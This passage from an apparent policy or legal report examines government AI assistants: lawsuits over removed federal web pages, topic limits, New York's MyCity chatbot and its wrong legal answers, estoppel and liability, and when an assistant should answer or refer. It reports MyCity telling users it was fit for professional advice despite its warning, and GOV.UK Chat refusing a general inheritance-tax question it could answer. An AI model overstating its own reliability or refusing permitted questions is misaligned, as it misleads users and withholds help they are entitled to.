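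The judge let the agencies keep the notices they had attached to restored pages, which called material on them inaccurate. He found that the plaintiffs had shown no injury from these notices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*. The plaintiffs, who by then included San Francisco, listed 222 pages, and the government did not appeal in time. The Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants' Final Compliance Report* (2025) explains that staff checked whether anyone had altered each page and whether the two documents were the reason. *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, by Public Citizen, whose lawyers brought the case, dates the last report to December 2025 and says the unlawfully removed pages were restored. Doctors had waited about ten months for the process to finish.

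Farmers' and environmental groups also sued the Department of Agriculture over deleted climate pages, relying partly on the Freedom of Information Act. The department agreed to restore content in May 2025 and later settled, according to NRDC's *Court Finalizes Settlement Requiring USDA to Release Critical Climate and Forest Data*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* describes a free-speech claim by authors whose papers were removed from a government patient-safety site. Hoffman (2026) reviews removals of federal health information and lists several other laws they may break, including the guarantee of due process and the statute on false statements.

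### The duty to give notice

The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) requires federal agencies to give "adequate notice when initiating, substantially modifying, or terminating significant information dissemination products".

In February 2025 Bates relied heavily on this duty. The agencies had given no notice, and HHS's own guidelines counted web pages as information dissemination products. The Act does not define "significant", so he used the dictionary meaning, roughly "important", and found that pages guiding medical practice qualified. The duty also helped make the deletion reviewable. He reasoned that if an agency must give notice before ending a page, the public seems to have a right to that page between the notice and the removal, so deleting it without notice affected people's rights.

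That was a preliminary finding about who was likely to win, and the agencies did not accept it. The Office of Personnel Management's *Final Status Report* (2025), filed in May, described a page-by-page review that included whether each page was "significant". The agencies concluded that none was, but offered notice for four pages anyway. Doctors for America's *Response to Defendants Status Report* (2025) objected that this contradicted the judge's finding and that the agencies were claiming unlimited discretion to decide what was significant. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the July ruling rests on OPM's lack of authority and on the absence of reasoning. The notice duty, which had been the basis for the emergency order, was not the main basis for the July ruling.

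The PRA also requires "timely and equitable access" to an agency's public information, and the doctors argued that this protected the pages while they were up. Under the Justice Department's narrower reading, an agency could not, for example, give the monthly jobs report to favoured news organisations a week before everyone else, but it could stop publishing the report after proper notice. The department argued that an agency would otherwise have to host discredited information forever. Bates did not decide the point in February, but another judge of the same court later came close to the department's view.

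No court has settled whether a public assistant is an information dissemination product. It probably is in the ordinary sense, since an agency uses it to distribute official information. If so, a federal agency owes notice when it launches an important assistant and when it substantially narrows the assistant's scope, even if every web page the assistant draws on stays online. An agency would reply that one line in a prompt is not a substantial change, but that would depend on what the line restricts. A rule that stops an assistant from discussing disability benefits affects far more people than one that stops it from writing poems.

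### A word the search engine ignored

Some earlier limits were much harder to see than a deleted page. POPLINE was a large database of research on reproductive health, run at Johns Hopkins University's school of public health with money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In early 2008 its managers made "abortion" a stop word, a term that the search software ignores, like "the" or "of". The research on abortion was still in the database, but people could not find it by searching for that word.

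A medical librarian in San Francisco noticed her searches were not working and wrote to ask why. The managers replied that they had made the change because the project was federally funded, and suggested other search terms. Librarians circulated the reply, and the press reported on it in early April. Michael Klag, the dean of the school, said he had only just learned of the restriction, strongly disagreed with it and had ordered the managers to restore the term immediately.

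USAID had queried two items in the database that it regarded as advocacy for abortion. The managers then blocked the whole subject, which USAID had not asked them to do. Nobody tested the decision in court, and a university is in a different legal position from a federal agency. But the episode shows how a funder's narrow complaint can lead cautious staff to impose a broad topic limit. The limit came to light because an expert user knew what the search should find and the managers answered her candidly. A member of the public would probably have concluded that the database had little on abortion.

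### Whether a changed prompt is a reviewable act

The doctors in 2025 had dead links, archived copies and two signed memos as evidence. People who suspect that an agency has changed a prompt usually have only screenshots of answers, and answers vary by chance. When America.gov's answers about the 2020 election changed overnight, outsiders could not tell whether anybody had made a decision.

In American law, the APA allows challenges only to "final agency action", unless another statute provides for review. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and if rights, obligations or legal consequences follow from it. The Justice Department argued that HHS had not ordered anyone to do anything by editing its own website. Bates answered in February that removing so many established pages was a discrete and authoritative act, unlike routine upkeep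 of a site. He added that a decision can be final even if the agency might later change its mind.

Applied to an assistant, the result probably depends on where in the organisation the limit originated:

- **A written instruction from senior officials** to keep the assistant off a subject resembles the HHS memo, and a court could review it on much the same reasoning.
- **An engineer's edit to the prompt** is a dated, deliberate change to a text, so it may count as a completed decision. Legal consequences are harder to show if the information is still on the agency's website.
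- **A single refusal** by the model looks least like agency action, since no official decided on it and the next user may get an answer.
- **A refusal trained into the model by its maker** involves no agency decision about the subject, although choosing the model was one.

In July the doctors won their challenge to the memos but lost their claim against the removals. An agency that sets topic limits without a memo or a record of its reasons could therefore be harder to sue than one that writes everything down. If a court did accept the case, however, the missing record would count against the agency, as it did against HHS.

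English law has no final-action rule, and courts there will review non-binding official guidance. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an authority with no duty to publish a policy on the law can still act unlawfully if it publishes one that claims to be complete but misleads by omission. A public assistant that says it covers only certain subjects should avoid that criticism. One that presents a partial answer as complete is more open to it, if judges are willing to treat its output like a written policy.

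Deadlines for suing also matter when an agency leaves out a subject without announcing it. A claimant in England must sue promptly, and normally within three months of the decision. That period may end before anyone notices the omission, though the court can extend it. Most claimants under the US Administrative Procedure Act have six years.

### Who could sue

An American claimant also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can put right. Bates found that the doctors' lost time and disrupted treatment were enough, although the Justice Department dismissed these losses as professional inconvenience.

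Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took a stricter view in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Four advocacy groups had sued over the removal of interactive tools, including EJScreen, a map that combined local data on pollution and population. They used the tools for reports, testimony and a website that drew data from EJScreen automatically. Contreras dismissed the case in March 2026. He held that the relevant section of the PRA "is not a public-disclosure law", so the groups had no right to the tools. The underlying data was still available from other sources, and he found no earlier case in which losing a preferred format counted as an injury. He also found the groups' account of their extra costs too vague. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case showed no appeal as of July 2026.

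Like EJScreen, a public assistant collects material that exists elsewhere and makes it easier to use. By Contreras's reasoning, if the assistant refuses to answer someone, that person loses only a convenience, because the material is still on the website.

Bates had rejected a similar argument from the government, that doctors could find the deleted pages in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. He replied that the archive might not hold every page, and that a doctor would need to know about it and have the page's old address. Someone who has never heard of a benefit has a similar problem. The page about it is public, but she does not know what to search for, which is why she asked the assistant. The disagreement is over whether information is available when it exists somewhere online, or only when a person who needs it has a realistic way of finding it.

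Contreras's approach is probably the better guide to how a federal court in Washington would now decide. He relied on a 2025 appeal ruling that had narrowed such claims, though he acknowledged that the appeal court's earlier decisions were inconsistent. Neither judge's decision binds other judges. A tax clinic or advice centre that uses an assistant every day, and can show cancelled appointments and extra staff hours, would have a better chance than a campaign group. An individual who missed a deadline has a clear injury, but correcting the prompt would not undo it.

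In England a claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Courts often accept that a charity working in the field has one, though the charity would still have to find out that the limit existed.

### Withdrawing a subject and never covering it

An agency that has never covered a subject is in a stronger legal position than one that withdraws it, because nobody has relied on answers the assistant never gave. The APA allows claims over a failure to act, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited them to specific steps the law requires. A citizen would need a statute that obliges the agency to publish the information, perhaps in a particular form. Such statutes exist. Contreras noted a 2025 ruling on federal spending data in which the court rejected substitutes because Congress had specified the format.

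Because of this distinction, an agency that launches with a wide scope takes on legal risk whenever it cuts back, while one that leaves out difficult subjects from the start may never have to explain itself. Reliance also takes time to build, so an assistant launched in 2026 cannot yet have users like the doctors, who had depended on CDC pages for years. But agencies that advertise their assistants as the quick way to get official answers invite that reliance, and Bates gave weight to the fact that HHS had encouraged it.

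### The case for leaving agencies some discretion

Agencies have good reasons to want freedom in choosing which subjects an assistant covers. Covering a subject means preparing the pages, testing the answers with experts and checking them again whenever the rules change. Staff who do this for a rarely used grant have less time for pensions. Judges are poorly placed to rank these tasks, and they generally recognise this. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a treatment programme for disabled children to spend the money on a wider one. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review how an agency divides a general budget if it stays within its statutory duties. The English Court of Appeal ruled similarly in *R v Cambridge Health Authority, ex parte B* (1995), declining to tell a health authority how to spend a limited budget even though a child's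 life was at stake. If agencies may make choices like these, they can presumably decide which subjects a chatbot covers first.

When an assistant starts giving dangerous advice about a medicine, staff should block the subject within the hour, without waiting for a notice period. The PRA requires "adequate" notice, which in an emergency could reasonably mean a prompt announcement afterwards. If every small edit could lead to a lawsuit, officials might also avoid improving the assistant, or decide not to offer one.

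These arguments justify leaving a subject out much better than they justify blocking answers that are already accurate. Leaving a subject out saves money, but blocking accurate answers takes work and saves only what the agency would have spent on keeping them accurate. In February 2025 the government gave Bates no evidence that restoring the health pages would be a burden, and he concluded that any burden was minimal. An agency that blocks a subject and cites scarce resources should be able to provide an estimate of that upkeep, such as the hours its staff would need to recheck the answers after each year's Budget.

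## Wrong answers and who bears the loss

An agency that decides to cover a subject has to keep its answers accurate. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave wrong answers, and anyone who acted on them risked fines and lawsuits and would have struggled to recover their losses from the city.

### The MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams launched New York City's chatbot for businesses as a pilot on 16 October 2023, alongside a plan for the responsible use of AI in city government. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (City of New York, 2023) said the chatbot would give owners "trusted information" on complying with regulations, finding incentives, and avoiding violations and fines.

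Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, tested it with questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. They published the results on 29 March 2024, in an article since reposted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). The table lists some of the wrong answers they and others found.

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
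|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who pay with them | Landlords must accept them, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| Tips | Employers may take workers' tips | They may not, though they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | Businesses have had to accept cash since November 2020 |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
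| Rent | A landlord may charge any amount | The city's many rent-stabilised flats have limits |
| Minimum wage | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |

Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, found the errors on lockouts and rent when she tried the chatbot. A week later, Entrepreneur magazine found that it gave the wrong minimum wage. That figure had been correct until the end of 2023, so the chatbot was probably repeating outdated information. Its answers also varied. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

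Adams acknowledged the problems on 2 April but kept the chatbot running, arguing that developers can only fix a new technology's faults by letting real users try it. By then the city had strengthened the warning on the page, previously a small note that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text told people to double-check its information and not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that when a journalist then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. A day later it was still producing new errors. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that it suggested an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

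The city corrected some answers and later appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. By January 2026 its page told visitors to ask only about New York City government and required them to accept the chatbot's limitations before starting. That month Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible budget saving, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup could not establish what the city paid to maintain it, but *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) cites reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it offline.

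### Errors inside the stated scope

The city had built the chatbot to answer questions about regulations and fines, so a ban on unrelated topics would not have prevented these errors. Such a ban would have blocked a request for a film review but allowed an owner's question about cash. The later instruction to ask only about city government had the same weakness.

The housing errors may have had a different cause. The Department of Small Business Services supplied the chatbot's information, and its pages may have contained little about tenants' rights. If so, a rule against answering without a supporting passage could have stopped some of those replies. The Markup found that the chatbot often gave answers without any links, although its page told users to check them. A rule requiring a supporting passage would not have caught an outdated minimum wage copied from an outdated page. To catch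 that error, staff would have needed to test the chatbot on ordinary questions whose answers they already knew. Fifty such questions, written by city inspectors, would probably have exposed most of the errors in the table before launch.

Experts told Offenhartz that other cities had reduced misinformation by limiting their chatbots to a narrower set of inputs. Los Angeles, for example, closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models. But Canada's Charlie was also scripted, and it answered only two of the auditor general's six questions correctly.

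Auditors asked two questions each about individual tax, business tax and benefits (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, 2025). Hogan, the auditor general, later told a parliamentary committee that the Canada Revenue Agency had given Charlie only general information about personal income tax, so Charlie struggled with business tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). Her testimony suggests that at least two of the six questions lay outside what Charlie covered. It should have told the auditors so and referred them elsewhere. The score therefore combines poor accuracy with poor coverage, and the audit does not separate wrong answers from non-answers. The comparison with other AI tools, which got five right, is also weak, because even if Charlie had been just as accurate, chance alone would have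 put it that far behind about one time in eight.

The Canada Revenue Agency had spent more than C$18 million on its chatbot Charlie since 2018–19, mostly on salaries, and its own testing had at one point shown only that Charlie met a 70% accuracy threshold, iPhone in Canada reports. The agency responded by widening the scope, and its document *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes expanding the newer generative chatbot's collection from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. The agency reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release but said it could not confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every conversation.

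The auditors also found that when the agency's own reviewers discovered that telephone staff had given a caller wrong information, nobody corrected it with the caller, who was likely to act on it.

### Claims for money

A person who loses money by following official advice can almost never use estoppel to make the US federal government honour that advice. Estoppel is a legal rule that can hold a party to what it said when someone else relied on it.

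The leading case concerns Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension for poor eyesight, who drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him that he would lose the pension only if he reached the limit two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule. The advice and the form were out of date, because Congress had changed the test to a single year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936, and OPM, the federal personnel agency, stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

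In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two against a man seeking benefits he had lost by following wrong official advice. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised by law. The Court reasoned that if an official's mistake could release money, officials who disliked a restriction on benefits could cancel it by giving people wrong advice. The Court had never upheld an estoppel claim for public money, although it left open whether estoppel might succeed in other kinds of case. OPM has since applied the decision to refuse an annual leave claim from someone who relied on mistaken official advice. Claimants could not recover the loss by suing for negligence either, because the statute that allows some damages claims against the federal government excludes misrepresentation.

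Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the main opinion, also made a practical argument that applies directly to topic limits. He warned that estoppel "might create not more reliable advice, but less advice", because agencies would cut back what they told the public to avoid liability, and that people who could not afford private advice would lose the most.

This is plausible, but Kennedy had in mind hundreds of thousands of employees, whom no agency can supervise perfectly. An agency can test an assistant before launch and correct an error for all its users at once. It therefore has more control over the assistant's mistakes than over a clerk's, which weakens the case for making the citizen bear the loss. But one uncorrected error can reach thousands of people, so the government could also have to pay more.

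Congress can make exceptions, and Kennedy listed several. Under a 1989 law, if someone didn't apply for certain Social Security benefits because the agency's staff misinformed them, the agency can treat them as having applied on the day they received the wrong information. The law refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee", so a claimant misled by an AI assistant would have to persuade the agency that its software counts as one.

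### Fines, prosecutions and tax penalties

Courts are more sympathetic when the government punishes someone for doing what it said was allowed. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating Communist activity led four witnesses to believe that they could rely on Ohio's privilege against self-incrimination. They refused to answer questions, and Ohio convicted them because another state law had removed the privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned all but one of the convictions as a breach of due process, calling what had happened "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State".

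The Court extended the defence in 1965, in a case where a Baton Rouge police chief had allowed civil rights demonstrators to gather across the street from a courthouse and Louisiana then convicted their leader of demonstrating near it. Punch and Jurists' *Cox v. Louisiana* describes the defence as a narrow exception to the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse, available only when the assurance comes from an official with sufficient authority.

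These defendants were not asking for public money, so the constitutional obstacle in Richmond's case did not arise. Justice Byron White drew a similar distinction in his separate opinion in *Richmond*. He argued that a court does not make officials break a statute when it stops the government from using its discretion to enforce a rule, but that paying Richmond would have broken one.

US tax law has a limited version of this protection, which covers penalties but not the tax owed. An IRS memo summarises section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, under which the agency must cancel a penalty that resulted from its own erroneous written advice if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it. Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.6404-0 Table of contents* lists among the conditions that the taxpayer requested the advice in writing and gave adequate, accurate information.

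The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant gives taxpayers a written reply based on the facts they type in, but it carries a notice that its answers are not written advice under section 6404(f), according to Procedurally Taxing's *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021). Taxpayers cannot use answers from the IRS's telephone staff to avoid penalties either.

### England and Air Canada

English law is somewhat more generous, at least in principle, because the doctrine of legitimate expectation can cover official advice. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), the judges held that taxpayers could rely on a statement only if it was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" and they had disclosed all the relevant facts. In *R (Davies and Gaines-Cooper) v HMRC* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that general guidance, in this case a published booklet on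 residence, could also bind the tax authority, but the taxpayers lost because the booklet, read as a whole, did not promise what they claimed.

A chatbot's disclaimer would probably count as a relevant qualification. Even a firm answer could not oblige an authority to do something outside its powers. A negligence claim may be more likely to succeed where an official deals directly with one person. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1996), a council had to compensate guest-house owners after its health officer made them carry out unnecessary building work.

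A private company has far less protection. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out the discount after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave a customer. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonably relying on that information caused a loss. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held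 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

As Business Law Today points out, a tribunal made this decision, not a court. The duty of care also rested on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, which a citizen does not have with a tax office. The airline relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

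Kevin Kim, who ran New York's Department of Small Business Services, mentioned the Air Canada incident at a panel in March 2024, shortly before The Markup's investigation appeared. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that the city could not risk losing people's trust. A government faces less legal risk than an airline, because the law makes it much harder for people to recover their losses from it.

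### An employer who follows the chatbot

Suppose a café owner in Queens consulted MyCity in April 2024 and read in its answers that she could refuse cash and that the minimum wage was $15. She put up a "cards only" sign and paid her three full-time workers $15 an hour for the next 26 weeks.

The city enforces the cash rule and can fine a business up to $1,000 for a first violation. Her best argument would come from *Raley*, since the government that fined her had also told her she was within the law. But *Raley* and *Cox* concerned criminal convictions, and a court might not extend them to a civil fine. The department behind the chatbot does not enforce the cash rule, so its authority is in doubt, and the page had warned her to check.

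Estoppel under New York law would be a weak alternative. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer relied on a building permit that the city had mistakenly issued for a tower above the height limit. The state's highest court refused to stop the city from enforcing the limit. If a formal permit does not bind the city, a chatbot's answer is unlikely to. The owner would probably depend on the leniency of an inspector or hearing officer.

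The wages are a separate matter because that money belongs to her workers. At $1 an hour for 40 hours a week, she has underpaid the three of them by $3,120 in total, which she owes whatever the chatbot told her. State law also lets workers claim interest and up to the same amount again in damages, unless the employer proves she had a good-faith basis for believing she was paying correctly. A record of the chatbot's answer could therefore save her up to $3,120, although the disclaimer would weaken it as evidence.

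She may have no such record. The city stated on its page that it would review questions to improve the service but otherwise delete data within 30 days, and the chatbot might have been giving a different answer by the time an inspector arrived. Her workers would have gone without their full pay for six months because of a conversation they knew nothing about, and the city would have borne none of these losses.

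The Markup noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information. But a business owner had reported inaccuracies to the head of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, which represents restaurants and bars.

### Reliance on automated guidance

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have done the fullest research on this problem, studying automated guidance across the US federal government from 2019 to 2023. They reviewed every agency's tools, interviewed officials, and looked most closely at the immigration service's Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant. They found that the tax tool gave answers about work clothes, medical expenses and charitable gifts that were inconsistent with the law, because it had asked too few questions or left out legal requirements.

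Blank and Osofsky call the underlying problem "simplexity", which means presenting the law as simpler than it is. Some simplification is unavoidable, and in *Conclusion* (2025) they describe a trade-off between representing the law accurately and explaining it accessibly. But the format of these tools makes the simplification harder to notice. A printed tax guide addresses everyone and lists exceptions beside the rule, whereas a tool that has just asked about a person's circumstances appears to have taken them into account.

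Wealthier taxpayers can pay an adviser and may later avoid a penalty by showing that they relied on expert advice. People who use the free government tool don't have that defence. Blank and Osofsky would let people avoid certain penalties if they reasonably relied on automated guidance. One objection is that, after an audit found a problem, a taxpayer could go back to the tool and try different facts until it gave a helpful answer. Blank and Osofsky reply that the IRS and the courts could still ask whether the reliance was reasonable and in good faith, and that the tool could record what the taxpayer entered and when.

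Their proposal works best when the tool's error leads someone to pay too little tax. If the tool wrongly tells someone that an expense is not deductible, she overpays, so there is no penalty for the IRS to cancel. She may never discover the mistake.

Their research informed the 2022 recommendations of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which found that agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on automated guidance. Three of its paragraphs deal with the consequences:

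- **Paragraph 18** asks agencies to let users obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time.
- **Paragraph 19** asks them to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against a penalty, and to announce their position prominently.
- **Paragraph 20** asks any agency that reserves the right to depart from a tool's explanation to announce this prominently, including in the written record.

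The first of these would have helped the café owner most. Paragraph 19 is weaker than it looks, because an agency can comply by considering a defence, rejecting it and announcing the rejection. ACUS can only make recommendations, and it addresses them to federal agencies, not cities.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

New York defended MyCity largely by pointing to its warnings. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, said the site clearly marked the chatbot as a pilot, told users about the risks, and encouraged them to check its answers and not to use them in place of professional advice. Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) quotes her as saying the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers.

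That defence has some merit, because no source of advice is perfect. GOV.UK Chat gets about one answer in ten wrong by its team's own strict measure, and Canada's telephone staff did much worse when auditors asked them general questions. People who see a warning at least know that they are taking a risk.

But users cannot tell from a general warning which answer is wrong. The café owner could have protected herself only by looking up the rules on cash and wages, the work the city had promised to save her. If she did not know a cash rule existed, she would not have known to look it up. MyCity's claim to be suitable for professional advice also undermined the warning. A disclaimer seems reasonable when each answer links to the official page behind it and the user can check it in a minute, but much less so without a link.

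Some critics would go further and argue that an agency should not offer answers on a subject unless it is willing to stand by them. This rule would give agencies a strong reason to test their assistants. Taken literally, though, it would shut down most of the tools that ACUS studied, because under *Richmond* a federal agency often has no power to honour a wrong answer about money. The public would then get less advice, as Kennedy warned.

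A narrower version is more practical, because many agencies have some discretion over the penalties they impose. A city could promise not to fine anyone who gave the assistant accurate facts, followed its answer in good faith, and kept a dated record. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant answers 10,000 questions a year about business rules, gets 10% wrong, and one wrong answer in 50 leads to a $1,000 fine. The city would forgo 20 fines, or $20,000 a year, far less than the half-million dollars Mamdani cited. If officials refused to make that promise for a particular subject, they would be admitting that they did not trust the assistant's answers, which would be a good reason to send those questions to staff.

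Waiving fines would not help the people harmed when a user acts on a wrong answer. If a landlord turns away a family because the chatbot told him he could refuse their voucher, the family loses the flat. The disclaimer does not protect them either, because they never saw it. An agency should therefore require greater accuracy before letting an assistant answer questions about what employers may do to workers or landlords to tenants, two subjects on which MyCity gave wrong answers.

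## Choosing between an answer, a partial answer, a referral and a refusal

A public assistant can answer a question in full, answer only the part it has good grounds for, refer the person to a named page, office or adviser, or refuse. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the person can get help elsewhere. Many agencies use a simpler test, which allows the assistant to give information but not advice.

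### Information and advice

American courts have long told their clerks to give the public only information about what a rule is, not advice about what a particular person should do. *Court Chatbots* (Souza and Zarnow, 2024), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, applies the same limit to software. It warns that an AI chatbot can start to sound like it is giving legal advice, so staff have to keep monitoring it.

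British immigration law separates general information from individual advice unusually precisely. The Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 defines immigration advice as advice that relates to a particular individual and makes it an offence for unqualified people to provide it. The Act exempts government staff, so an official assistant could probably go further in advising individuals than a private one. In health, software intended to diagnose a patient or recommend treatment can count as a medical device, but a page listing symptoms does not.

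Many questions fall between the two. The person gives a few facts and asks what the rule means for their case, as in the middle column of these invented examples.

| Field | General information | A rule applied to stated facts | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | "What are the capital gains tax rates?" | "I sold a flat I used to live in. Do I owe tax?" | "Should I sell this year or next?" |
| Benefits | "Who can claim Carer's Allowance?" | "I look after my father 40 hours a week and have a part-time job. Can I claim?" | "Should I cut my hours so that I can claim?" |
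| Immigration | "How long can a visitor stay?" | "I arrived five months ago. Can I stay for two more?" | "Should I apply from here or go home first?" |
| Law | "How long do I have to appeal?" | "My decision letter is dated 3 March. Am I too late?" | "Is my appeal worth making?" |
| Health | "Who can get a free flu vaccine?" | "I'm 58 and have asthma. Do I qualify?" | "Should I have it while I'm taking these tablets?" |

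An agency that treats the questions in the middle column as advice will turn away many of the questions people ask. If it treats them as plain information, its assistant will give definite answers based on incomplete facts. A conditional answer avoids both problems. The assistant states the rule, applies it to the facts it has, and names the facts that could change the result. GOV.UK Chat did this well when LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. It gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, said that £5,000 was below it, and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

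The assistant was less successful when a writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On her third attempt, a message said the response did not meet the content guidelines and suggested that she rephrase. She did, but it still would not answer. The tax authority declines to give tax-planning advice, so the assistant had some reason for caution. But GOV.UK explains that gifts to a spouse or a charity are usually exempt, and that most other gifts escape the tax if the giver lives for seven more years. The assistant could have told her that without recommending anything.

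The same assistant had told LITRG's tester that a heating payment did not have to be repaid, without knowing the person's total income. So it gave a personal answer without the facts it needed, yet refused a question it could have answered in general terms. The wording may explain the difference, since "how do I reduce" sounds like a request for advice and "do I need to" sounds like a request for a fact.

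### The tax-free childcare answer

The Times reported a more instructive case when GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026. According to *The model is not the service* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

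The government's guidance page *Tax-Free Childcare* rules out a claim if either partner expects an adjusted net income above £100,000 in the current tax year. A person with exactly £100,000 still qualifies, so the assistant may have reached the correct conclusion, but it did not tell the user that one more pound would end the entitlement.

Salary alone does not determine whether someone qualifies, because the limit applies to adjusted net income. This is total taxable income minus certain reliefs, which, according to *Personal Allowances*, include pension contributions and donations made through Gift Aid, a tax relief on charitable giving. Someone with a £100,000 salary and £50 of taxable savings interest is over the limit. If they give £40 to charity through Gift Aid, it counts as £50 for tax purposes and they qualify again. Someone who earns £105,000 and puts £6,000 into a pension would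 also be within the limit.

IBTimes UK's *This Government Childcare Scheme Could Save Working Parents Nearly £100 a Month* (2026) reports that the scheme is worth up to £2,000 a year for each child. CASE's *Childcare support could be substantially improved without substantial Government cost* (2026) points out that families in England lose all of it, along with their funded childcare hours for working parents, once one parent's earnings pass the upper limit. A parent earning just under the limit who believed there was none might accept a small bonus and lose several thousand pounds.

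Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told The Times that the assistant's tax answers were misleading and gave the impression of advice, particularly on childcare. The department responsible said the answers were appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. People ask whether someone earning exactly £100,000 can claim because they are close to a limit. An answer that leaves out the limit fails them even when its conclusion is right, though the department has a point if the conclusion is the only test.

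The assistant could give a good partial answer in three or four sentences. It would explain that each partner can have an adjusted net income of up to and including £100,000, and that other income counts towards this limit while pension contributions and Gift Aid donations are deducted. It would link to both guidance pages. It could then ask whether the £100,000 was salary alone or total income after those deductions, and whether a partner earned more. It would not need to say whether to take the pay rise.

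GOV.UK Chat can already ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. This request may not have looked ambiguous, because it contained a clear figure and question. Only someone who knows the rule would notice that facts were missing, so the assistant would have to look up the rule before deciding whether to ask.

### A rule for deciding when to answer

A simple calculation shows how accurate an assistant needs to be before it should answer. Let *p* be the chance that its answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer, *h* the harm of a wrong one, and *r* the value of a referral, all measured against leaving the person where they started. On average, an answer is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*. The assistant should answer when that is more than the referral is worth:

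*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* > *r*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > (*h* + *r*) / (*b* + *h*)

As an illustration, the table sets *b* at 1 and compares a referral worth half as much as a right answer with one worth nothing.

| Harm of a wrong answer | Example | Threshold if *r* = 0.5 | Threshold if *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | A wasted trip to an office | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| *h* = 4 | A benefit claimed some months late | 0.90 | 0.80 |
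| *h* = 19 | A missed deadline for an immigration appeal | 0.975 | 0.95 |

If a referral would be worthless, the assistant needs less confidence to answer, because the person loses nothing by not being referred. It still needs high confidence when a mistake could do serious harm, since a wrong answer about an appeal, for example, can be far worse than none. Any useful referral is better than a bare refusal, which gives the person nothing.

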